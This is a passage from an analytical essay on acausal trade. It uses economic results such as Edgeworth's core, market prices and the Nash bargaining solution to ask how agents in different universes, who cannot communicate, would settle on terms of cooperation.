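The coalition that blocked earlier no longer gains anything by leaving out one A-agent. It used to save the 2 + y goods it was making for that agent. Now the excluded agent wants exactly the same goods as the A-agents in the coalition, so A-goods are a public good among them, and whatever the coalition makes to satisfy its own A-agents also satisfies the excluded agent.

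More generally, a coalition with members from both sides can make them all better off only if the total numbers of A-goods and B-goods both rise. But then everyone outside the coalition also gains, which is impossible if the split was efficient. So only a coalition from one side could block an efficient split. Suppose that when some B-agents leave, the outsiders respond selfishly and everyone makes goods for their own values. The B-agents then get 1 per universe, which is more than 2 − 2y only if y is more than 1/2. The core therefore contains every y from 0 to 1/2, whether there are two agents or two million.

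The limit is the same if the B-agents expect the worst possible response, because A-agents who make only A-goods already provide them no benefit. If the others instead kept to the original plan, any B-agent could switch from making two A-goods to making one B-good without losing anything. No agreement would then be stable, so the core would be empty.

This matches Treutlein's condition for very large populations, which depends on the share of universes with each value system, not on the number of universes.

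If each side has m value systems with equally many holders, a coalition can gain only by leaving out all the holders of a value system, and the largest y in the core is 2/(3m + 1). With two value systems per side, the core therefore extends up to y = 0.286 whether each side has two universes or a hundred. How far the core shrinks depends on the number of distinct value systems, and the number of agents has no effect by itself.

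Suppose 100 A-agents share one value system while 100 B-agents all have different ones. No B-agent can trade without the A-agents, who can do without any particular B-agent. Among splits that treat the B-agents alike, the core runs from almost exactly the one-for-one swap up to y = 1/2, so nearly the whole range favours the A-agents. They are in the position of the single large trader who owned all the apples. If the A-agents were instead divided equally between two value systems, either group could join with 51 B-agents to block any y above 0.013. As in Shitovitz's theorem, two large rivals facing many small traders are nearly enough to shrink the core to the one-for-one swap.

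Treutlein leaves open whether agents fall into a few clusters with similar values or each have their own. He points out that if everyone has different values, an agent's own universe may no longer be a negligible part of what it cares about, and the situation could be more like one with few players.

### Values that partly overlap

Many agents probably share some values and differ in others. Forethought's article *Moral public goods are a big deal* distinguishes idiosyncratic goods, which only one person values, from consensus goods, which everyone values. In its main example, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with a consensus good that they all value a thousandth as much. Each person gets a utility of 1 if everyone makes simulations, and 1,000 if everyone makes the consensus good.

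These gains grow with the number of people, but they leave little to bargain over. Suppose people kept more than 1,000 of the million galaxies for simulations. Everyone keeping some would then gain if they all gave up the same small fraction of what they kept. In an efficient outcome, people therefore keep at most 0.1% of the galaxies, and the only dispute is over who keeps that share.

More is at stake if each side has its own consensus good. Gloor's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (2018), a draft on cooperation between universes, describes "compromise clusters" of this kind, in which one group of value systems shares one priority and a second group another. To add this to the example in which every agent has different values, suppose all A-agents also like a common A-good, worth 0.01 to each of them, compared with 1 for a good of their own kind. Suppose too that the B-agents have a similar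 common good, and that each universe still makes twice as many goods for the other side as for its own.

With ten agents on each side, a common A-good is worth 0.1 to all the A-agents together, so nobody makes any, and the largest y in the core is 0.065. With 1,000 agents on each side, a common A-good is worth 10 to the A-agents together, and everyone does better if all capacity goes to the two common goods. Nobody can exclude an A-agent from enjoying the common A-goods, so the core again contains every y up to 1/2. In this example, the core first narrows as new value systems are added, then widens again once there are enough of them to make the common goods worth producing.

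Forethought assumes for most of its argument that people value additional goods as much as the first ones, and acknowledges that its conclusions can fail for other preferences. For example, people who always spend a fixed share of their resources on each kind of good will not spend more on consensus goods when cooperation makes them cheaper.

Gloor is less enthusiastic about numbers, and argues that the gains come from shared priorities and comparative advantage rather than from having many participants. Both views can be right. A consensus good benefits each additional person who values it without requiring more resources. But an agent's attention is rival, so each value system it tries to serve leaves less for the others.

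Gloor also thinks that working out what other value systems want takes a lot of effort, and suggests that people cooperate mainly with those they already know, which would limit competition. If everyone traded within a cluster that had two value systems on each side, splits up to y = 0.286 would remain possible however many clusters there were. Gloor expects clusters to overlap, which would narrow the range, just as overlapping deals did in Edgeworth's market where each trader had only a few partners.

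### When similar agents decide alike

Agents with entirely different values may still be unable to compete if they reason in the same way. Under the "superrational" reasoning that Oesterheld takes from Douglas Hofstadter, an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose, which affects how agents compete as well as why they cooperate.

Suppose y is 0.4 and one A-agent considers offering the B-agents better terms if they drop another A-agent. If the other A-agent reasons the same way, it makes the same offer, so neither replaces the other and both end up with worse terms. An A-agent who understands this has no reason to make the offer.

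If all A-agents always decide alike, and so do all B-agents, each side is effectively a single large trader, even without any agreement to act together. The only possible coalitions are then one whole side, the other whole side, and everybody. These are also the only coalitions in the economy with one agent on each side, so the core contains every y up to 1/2 even if there are a thousand different value systems.

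Forethought sees an advantage in the same mechanism. Someone who contributes to a consensus good usually has a reason to stop and let others contribute. An agent that expects similar agents to stop if it does has no such reason, so nobody needs to enforce the contributions. But undercutting a rival also means doing something that one's counterparts are not doing, so correlated decisions that prevent free riding can prevent competition too.

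A possible reply is that agents with different values may reason independently. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with others. An A-agent could then undercut a rival with different values without expecting the rival to do the same.

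But this reply also weakens the reason to trade. Treutlein proves that if agents' actions are independent, only Nash equilibria remain, and in these examples nobody trades in a Nash equilibrium. For competition to work, an agent's decision must be correlated with its partners' decisions on the other side, but not too closely with its rivals' decisions.

In the one-for-one swap, the earlier condition on correlation requires a B-agent to be more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate when the A-agent does than when it doesn't. If the B-agent is equally likely to match either choice, the two must make the same choice more than 75% of the time. To be able to replace the first A-agent, a rival must also match the B-agent more than 75% of the time. The two A-agents then make different choices less than half the time, so they must agree at least slightly more often than two coin tosses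 would. If each side could make ten goods for the other instead of two, matching more than 55% of the time would be enough, and the rivals could be completely independent. Trade and competition are therefore compatible, but they are hardest to combine when the gains from trade are small or the correlation is very strong.

When several agents share each value system, cooperation must also meet a further condition. *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, an explainer that Chi Nguyen co-wrote, argues that if enough agents make decisions correlated with ours, their total number doesn't matter, and whether cooperation is worthwhile depends on how strongly our choice affects what we should expect from agents with other values, relative to agents with our own. In the two-universe example, the swap is worthwhile only if an A-agent's choice shifts its expectations about B-agents at least half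 as much as its expectations about other A-agents.

The explainer calls the size of the ratio "highly contested". It argues that agents with different values may still reason alike, because successful agents tend to reason in similarly effective ways. Nguyen personally thinks the ratio is high enough for cooperation. Forethought's authors disagree with each other about how closely values and decision procedures are linked, and Gloor lists it as an open question whether most copies of one's decision procedure share one's values. Treutlein shows that doubting whether agents with other values reason as we do has the same effect as thinking there are fewer of them.

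Agents might also trade by predicting each other individually, without relying on a general similarity. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a forum post about common objections, notes that in classic acausal trade you usually want to verify that the other agent is cooperating, while in cooperation through similarity you don't. A B-agent who can examine each A-agent separately could predict that one demands y = 0.4 and another only y = 0.1, and trade only with the second. This is closer to the exclusion that Edgeworth's argument requires, although the A-agents would still need to make their demands independently.

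### Compromises that a smaller group would reject

So far, we have assumed that everyone who takes part in a deal has something to offer. Treutlein also studies groups in which some members contribute little. He criticises his own bargaining model for assuming that one refusal destroys the whole compromise, when the others could cooperate among themselves. If some agents would do better in a smaller group, everyone must also work out, without communicating, which group to join.

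In one of his examples, three players live in separate universes and each has the options below. The numbers in brackets are the payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3, and each player's total is the sum of their payoffs from all three universes.

| | Serve yourself | Serve players 1 and 2 | Serve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | (3, 0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Player 2 | (0, 3, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
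| Player 3 | (0, 0, 3) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | not available |

If everyone serves themselves, each gets 3. The Nash bargaining solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and gives player 3 about 5.67. Player 3 gains the most while doing nothing for the others, because the others give up little by serving player 3. Players 1 and 2 could get 5 each by serving only each other, so the Nash solution is outside the core. The outcome (5, 5, 3), in which player 3 gains nothing from trade, is in the core.

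Treutlein proves that if utilities are additively separable, a stable outcome exists as long as coalitions are sufficiently pessimistic about outsiders. A coalition must expect each outsider to join the group, and adopt the efficient plan for that group, that is worst for the coalition. Outsiders may ignore the coalition's interests, but they don't harm themselves just to punish it. The theorem shows that the core is nonempty, but not that it is small. When many agents share two value systems, the core is also nonempty, but it contains every y up to 1/2.

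The result can fail if coalitions expect outsiders to act selfishly. In another of his three-player examples, player 3 instead benefits when the other two act selfishly.

| | Serve yourself | Serve players 1 and 2 | Serve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | (5, 0, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |
| Player 2 | (0, 5, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |
| Player 3 | (0, 0, 5) | not available | not available |

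Without cooperation, the payoffs are (5, 5, 15). If players 1 and 2 serve everyone, the payoffs are (6, 6, 17), which is better for all three. But players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by serving only each other, which leaves player 3 with 5. Player 3 would object, because it expects 15 if the others act selfishly. No outcome gives players 1 and 2 at least 8 each and player 3 at least 15, so the core is empty.

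Player 3's objection assumes that players 1 and 2 would stop cooperating with each other if player 3 refused to take part, but they would have no reason to stop. Under the more pessimistic assumption in the theorem, player 3 expects only 5 alone, and (8, 8, 5) is stable. Treutlein concludes that what everyone would get by acting selfishly is a poor starting point for dividing the gains from cooperation. He suggests starting from the most that each player could get alone if the others adopted the worst of their efficient plans, which is 5 for each player here.

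This prevents player 3 from demanding 15, but it doesn't always make the Nash bargaining solution stable, though Treutlein proposes it for that purpose. In his earlier example, the starting point remains 3 for each player, so the Nash solution is unchanged at (4.33, 4.33, 5.67), and players 1 and 2 would still do better by leaving player 3 out.

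## What would lead parties who cannot communicate to choose market prices?

Competition can rule out most terms of trade, but parties who cannot communicate must still each choose the same terms from those that remain. They could choose market prices. In writing on acausal trade, the main alternative is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. When the two sides are mirror images, as in the two-universe example, both give the one-for-one swap. In less symmetrical economies, they can give very different terms.

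### Market prices and the Nash solution compared

Suppose there are four nut owners for every apple owner, and everyone still has utility √(xy). Each group of five owns one apple and four nuts, and can reach a total utility of 2. At market prices an apple costs four nuts. The apple owner sells half the apple for two nuts and gets a utility of 1. Each nut owner buys an eighth of an apple for half a nut and gets 0.25. If the five bargain as individuals who get nothing without agreement, the Nash solution divides the total equally, giving everyone 0.4. An apple owner and a nut owner would block this split, because they receive 0.8 between them and could get 1 by trading only with each other.

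The market outcome and the Nash solution can also differ when there are as many nut owners as apple owners. Suppose each owner starts with one unit and everyone has utility x^(3/4) y^(1/4), where x is apples and y is nuts. People then spend three quarters of their income on apples, so an apple costs three nuts, and each apple owner ends up with three quarters of a unit of both goods. The Nash solution gives each side half, because both sides would have zero utility without a deal. With at least two traders of each type, two apple owners and one nut owner can block the equal split, because trading among themselves gives them a total utility of 2^(3/4), or about 1.68, compared with 1.5 under the equal split.

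The Nash solution also depends on who counts as a negotiator. The last column of the table shows the solution when all the apple owners bargain as one bloc and all the nut owners as another.

| Economy | Trader | Market prices | Nash solution among individuals | Nash solution between two blocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four nut owners per apple owner, utility √(xy) | Apple owner | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| | Nut owner | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
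| Equal numbers, utility x^(3/4) y^(1/4) | Apple owner | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | Nut owner | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A more general version of the Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains after raising each gain to a power, so that some parties can count for more than others. In both economies, the market outcome maximises such a product if each person's power is the market value of their endowment (4 and 1 in the first economy, 3 and 1 in the second). The ordinary Nash solution weights everyone equally.

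Treutlein follows John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in weighting each type of agent by its prior probability, so that splitting one type into two identical ones doesn't change the outcome. Four fifths of the traders in the first economy are nut owners, so this rule again gives everyone 0.4.

### Supply and demand for utility

A forum post, *Acausal trade naturally results in the Nash bargaining solution*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that supply and demand lead to the Nash solution. Its example is two AIs, one of which wants only apples and the other only oranges. Each can make four of the other's fruit by giving up three of its own. Let x and y be the two parties' gains in utility, and let p be a price at which one party's utility exchanges for the other's. The post requires that

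- the books balance, so that y = px, and
- no feasible outcome has a higher total value, px + y, at that price.

Only the Nash solution meets both conditions. Along any line on which px + y is constant, xy is largest where px = y. If an outcome meets both conditions, no feasible outcome lies above the line through it, so none has a larger xy.

But this argument puts a price on utility, whereas ordinary markets price goods. In the economy where an apple is worth three nuts, the two utilities always add up to 1 in an efficient outcome, so the only price that supports an interior split is one for one, and payments balance when each side gets half. In the goods market, the apple owner trades a quarter of an apple for three quarters of a nut. This trade balances at three nuts per apple, but the apple owner gains three times as much utility as the nut owner. Ownership enters the post's calculation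 only through what each side could get without a deal. The post leaves open how to determine that fallback and how to extend the argument to more than two parties.

### Why equilibrium does not select the terms

Another way to look for common terms is to ask which expectations about each other are consistent with every party choosing well. The natural test is dependency equilibrium, which evaluates each action by what it indicates about the other parties.

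Formally, let s be a probability distribution over everyone's actions together. It is a dependency equilibrium if, for every action a that player i might take under s,

E[uᵢ | a] ≥ E[uᵢ | a′] for every alternative a′.

If an action has zero probability under s, the expectation conditional on it is undefined. The definition therefore uses a sequence of distributions that converges to s, each giving every action positive probability, and compares the limits of the conditional expectations.

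In one of Treutlein's examples, each universe holds one of two value systems, with equal probability. It can either make 2 units of utility for each value system, or 3 for its own and none for the other. Universes with the same values act alike. An agent who knows of ten other universes expects 12 + 10q from cooperating, where q is the probability that universes with the other values cooperate if those with its own values do. It expects 18 + 10q′ from being selfish, where q′ is the probability that universes with the other values cooperate if those with its own values are selfish. Cooperation is therefore best when q exceeds q′ by at least 0.6. With only one other universe, the two expectations are 3 + q and 4.5 + q′, so cooperation is never worthwhile.

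This concept allows trade, but it allows nearly any trade, since every outcome at least as good for everyone as some Nash equilibrium qualifies. Treutlein's proof constructs beliefs under which everyone is almost certain that all will follow the plan, but thinks that if they departed from it, the others would turn out to be playing the Nash equilibrium. A departure is then evidence that the others are not cooperating, so nobody expects to gain by departing. The probability of a departure can be arbitrarily small, so in the limit everyone is certain that all will follow the plan.

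The same beliefs support any plan of this kind, however little each side gives the other. In the two-universe example, each side could devote a tenth of its capacity to the other, and both would get 1.1. These beliefs resemble the expectations that let a seller and two buyers settle on any price in Rubinstein and Wolinsky's market.

Outcomes that rest on threats can also be dependency equilibria. In another of Treutlein's games, both players get 3 in the Nash equilibrium, but one can threaten an action that would make it lose 1 and the other lose 6. If they bargain from that threat, the Nash bargaining solution gives the threatened player 2.5 and the other 4.75. This outcome is a dependency equilibrium, although the threatened player would have been better off with no deal. Treutlein thinks threats should matter even less in acausal cooperation than in ordinary bargaining, since rational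 agents should refuse to give in to them. The equilibrium concept doesn't imply this, and he says that on its own it won't help to narrow down what agents should expect of each other.

### The Nash solution as a focal point

Something other than equilibrium must therefore pick out the terms. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. Treutlein argues that the Nash bargaining solution could be one, because agents who look for plausible principles are likely to find the same ones. The usual principles are that

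- nobody loses by taking part,
- no possible gain goes unused,
- the result doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utility, and
- relabelling the players changes nothing.

Adding either of two requirements leaves only the Nash solution. One is that removing options nobody would have chosen doesn't change the outcome. The other is that if some players' payoffs are fixed and the rest renegotiate, the rest get the same payoffs as before.

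He adds some evidence that other thinkers would find the same rule. It is simple to state, and it also emerges from a standard model in which two sides take turns making offers, with a small chance that talks break down after each one. He reports that Google Scholar searches return over ten times as many papers on it as on its best-known competitor, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could gain. (The two rules give the same splits in both economies in the table.) He admits that fame and being published first may explain part of the gap in papers, and that the whole argument is a judgement of psychological plausibility, with no game-theoretic analysis behind it.

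Simpler rules have worse problems. The one-for-one rule in *Acausal trade* depends on how utility is scaled. Doubling the numbers that represent one side's utility would change which deal counts as fair without changing anyone's preferences. Scaling everyone's utility to have the same variance avoids this, but it can leave a participant worse off than with no deal. In an example of Treutlein's, the outcome with the highest total after scaling gives one player 3 more than no deal and the other 1 less, so the second player would refuse. For the same reason, he sets aside a bargaining solution that Armstrong proposed in 2013.

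He also has a reservation about the Nash solution. Because relabelling the players must not matter, the rule may treat people equally even if they contribute very different amounts. He thinks fairness should take contributions into account. Market prices are one way to do this.

### The case for market prices

No published work appears to apply a core limit theorem to acausal trade. Treutlein comes closest, but his theorem about the core concerns whether stable compromises exist, not whether they narrow towards market prices. The argument for market prices therefore has to be put together from results in economics.

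The main premise of the argument for market prices is that no subgroup would object to them. Boyd's *The Edgeworth Conjecture* contrasts Edgeworth's "bottom-up" approach, which starts from bargaining, with the "top-down" maximisation of social welfare. The Nash solution is top-down, since everyone applies one formula to the whole group. An apple owner who considers the equal split of 0.4 can work out that a pair would do better alone, and that every nut owner can work this out too. The apple owner then has to guess which smaller group the others will join. Market prices avoid this problem because no group can gain by leaving. The Nash solution can also be unstable in Treutlein's own examples.

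Stability also makes it less important for everyone to use the same rule. If all parties choose terms that give nobody a reason to leave, they can disagree about everything else and, when there are many of them, lose little. In the example where A-agents and B-agents all have different values, suppose each side acts on the stable terms that most favour itself. Both sides then keep a share y of their capacity, and everyone gets 2 − y. With one agent on each side, y can be as high as 0.5, so both may get 1.5 instead of 2. With ten on each side, y is at most 0.065, so everyone gets at least 1.93.

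Market terms may also require less knowledge. An acausal trader only needs to know what to do with its own capacity, not the whole allocation. With utility √(xy), an apple owner at market prices gives away half of the apple whether there are four nut owners or forty, and each nut owner gives away half a nut. Under the Nash solution among individuals, an apple owner facing n nut owners keeps 1/(n + 1) of the apple, so it must know n. The fixed half at market prices is a special feature of √(xy), and with most preferences the amount to give away depends on the price.

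The Nash solution also depends on attitudes to risk. In the economy with one apple owner and one nut owner, replace the nut owner's utility by its square root. The nut owner ranks every bundle as before but is more averse to gambles. The Nash solution now gives the apple owner two thirds of everything, while the market outcome is still half each. (Where traders are unsure whether the others exist, attitudes to risk affect market prices as well.)

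The order of discovery also favours market prices, if what our thinkers found first is a guide to what other civilisations will find. Jevons and Walras were writing equations for market exchange in the 1870s, and Nash published his bargaining solution in 1950.

This argument applies only if smaller groups could make their own arrangements. If a group's members cannot communicate, they can act on a better deal only if each can predict that the others will do the same. Market prices also apply directly only to private goods, whereas the Nash solution is defined for shared goods and for actions that harm some parties.

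### Several prices, disputed endowments and heavy computation

Some economies have several equilibrium prices, so parties who have decided on market terms could still choose different ones. Bewley (1973), in *Edgeworth's Conjecture*, showed that when a market has enough traders, and each resembles many others, every core allocation is close, in a strong sense, to a competitive equilibrium. He concluded that the core of most large markets breaks up into separate pieces. Adding traders doesn't help anyone choose among these pieces.

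Traders who guess wrong may lose little utility. In the earlier economy with prices of 1/2, 1 and 2 nuts per apple, if each trader gives away only what its own favourite price requires, both have a utility of about 1.61, compared with 1.65 at the middle price and about 1 without trade. The middle price would be a natural focal point in that economy, but only because the two traders are mirror images of each other.

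Agreeing on a price doesn't determine who serves whom. Suppose 100 A-agents and 100 B-agents, all with different values, have settled on the one-for-one rate. If each A-agent serves one B-agent at random, about 37% of the B-agents get nothing. If each divides its capacity evenly among all 100, everyone gets the market outcome, but every agent must learn 100 value systems. Bargaining solutions have a similar problem. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players can reach payoffs of (1, 1) through many different pairs of actions. If one picks an action worth (2, −1) and the other picks one worth (0.5, 0.5), the second gets −0.5, which is worse than no deal. Treutlein expects such ties to be rare and thinks agents could choose the symmetrical action when they occur.

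Parties who choose market prices must also agree on who owns what. In the economy where an apple is worth three nuts, suppose the nut owners think the right starting point is an equal share for everyone, perhaps because all would have accepted that before learning who they were. Everyone would then start with half an apple and half a nut, nobody would want to trade, and each would have a utility of 0.5. Both sides are using market prices, but they get different answers. If the apple owner gives a quarter of an apple, as its own calculation requires, and the nut owner gives half a nut, the apple owner ends up with a utility of about 0.68 and the nut owner with about 0.30. A similar dispute can arise with the Nash solution, over what each party would get without a deal.

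Traders in an ordinary market discover prices by making offers. Acausal traders have no offers to respond to, so each must compute an equilibrium alone and arrive at the same one as everybody else. Finding an equilibrium from scratch is computationally hard in general.

### Clusters and norms

Ngo's *A sketch of acausal trade in practice* deals with this burden by simplifying the problem. A very advanced civilisation would develop a science of how civilisations turn out and test it with simulations. It would then sort other civilisations into broad clusters by their values and their willingness and ability to cooperate. If only a few bargaining solutions have good theoretical properties, it could follow each one in proportion to the number of civilisations that prefer it. Complete solutions may be intractable, so Ngo suggests approximating them by the deals that whole clusters would make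 if they could negotiate. For example, a cluster of individualist civilisations might become somewhat more collectivist in exchange for a collectivist cluster becoming somewhat more individualist. Civilisations would have a reason to make themselves easy to predict.

Mixing rules in this way can produce an unstable compromise. If half of all civilisations favour the market outcome in the three-nut economy and half favour the Nash solution, the apple owner's share is 0.625. Two apple owners and one nut owner would then receive 1.625 together, but they could make 1.68 by trading only among themselves. Treating whole clusters as traders also removes competition. Replacing ten value systems on each side with two clusters raises the largest y in the core from 0.065 to 0.286. Coarser groupings are easier for everyone to arrive at independently, but they leave more to bargain over.

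Ngo also notes that clusters need weights for "how real they are", and that choosing these weights for different kinds of universe may be arbitrary. In a market, these weights would be part of the endowments. One reader objected that real agents can only approximate ideal reasoning, and that two agents are very unlikely to use the same approximations unless they are exact copies, who share the same values and so have nothing to trade. Another replied that ordinary trade already relies on rough predictions of what other people will do.

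Under another proposal, each civilisation would ask what the whole population of acausal traders would value or tolerate, and act on that. Many others would then reward it at once, without deals between particular partners. The results would mostly be norms, such as getting another civilisation's consent before entering its region, because norms are simple to write down and many kinds of mind might reach them independently. Some sceptics expect civilisations to merge all their values into one utility function instead. Supporters of norms answer that values can be merged in several ways, and that a merged function would last only if no group of civilisations could do better by combining against it.

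This is the same kind of stability that defines the core, but here it does less to determine the terms. A norm that benefits everyone is a public good, and a civilisation that would have gained a lot from expanding into other regions gives up more by following it than one that would have stayed at home. As with most public goods, adding more participants wouldn't settle how to divide that sacrifice.
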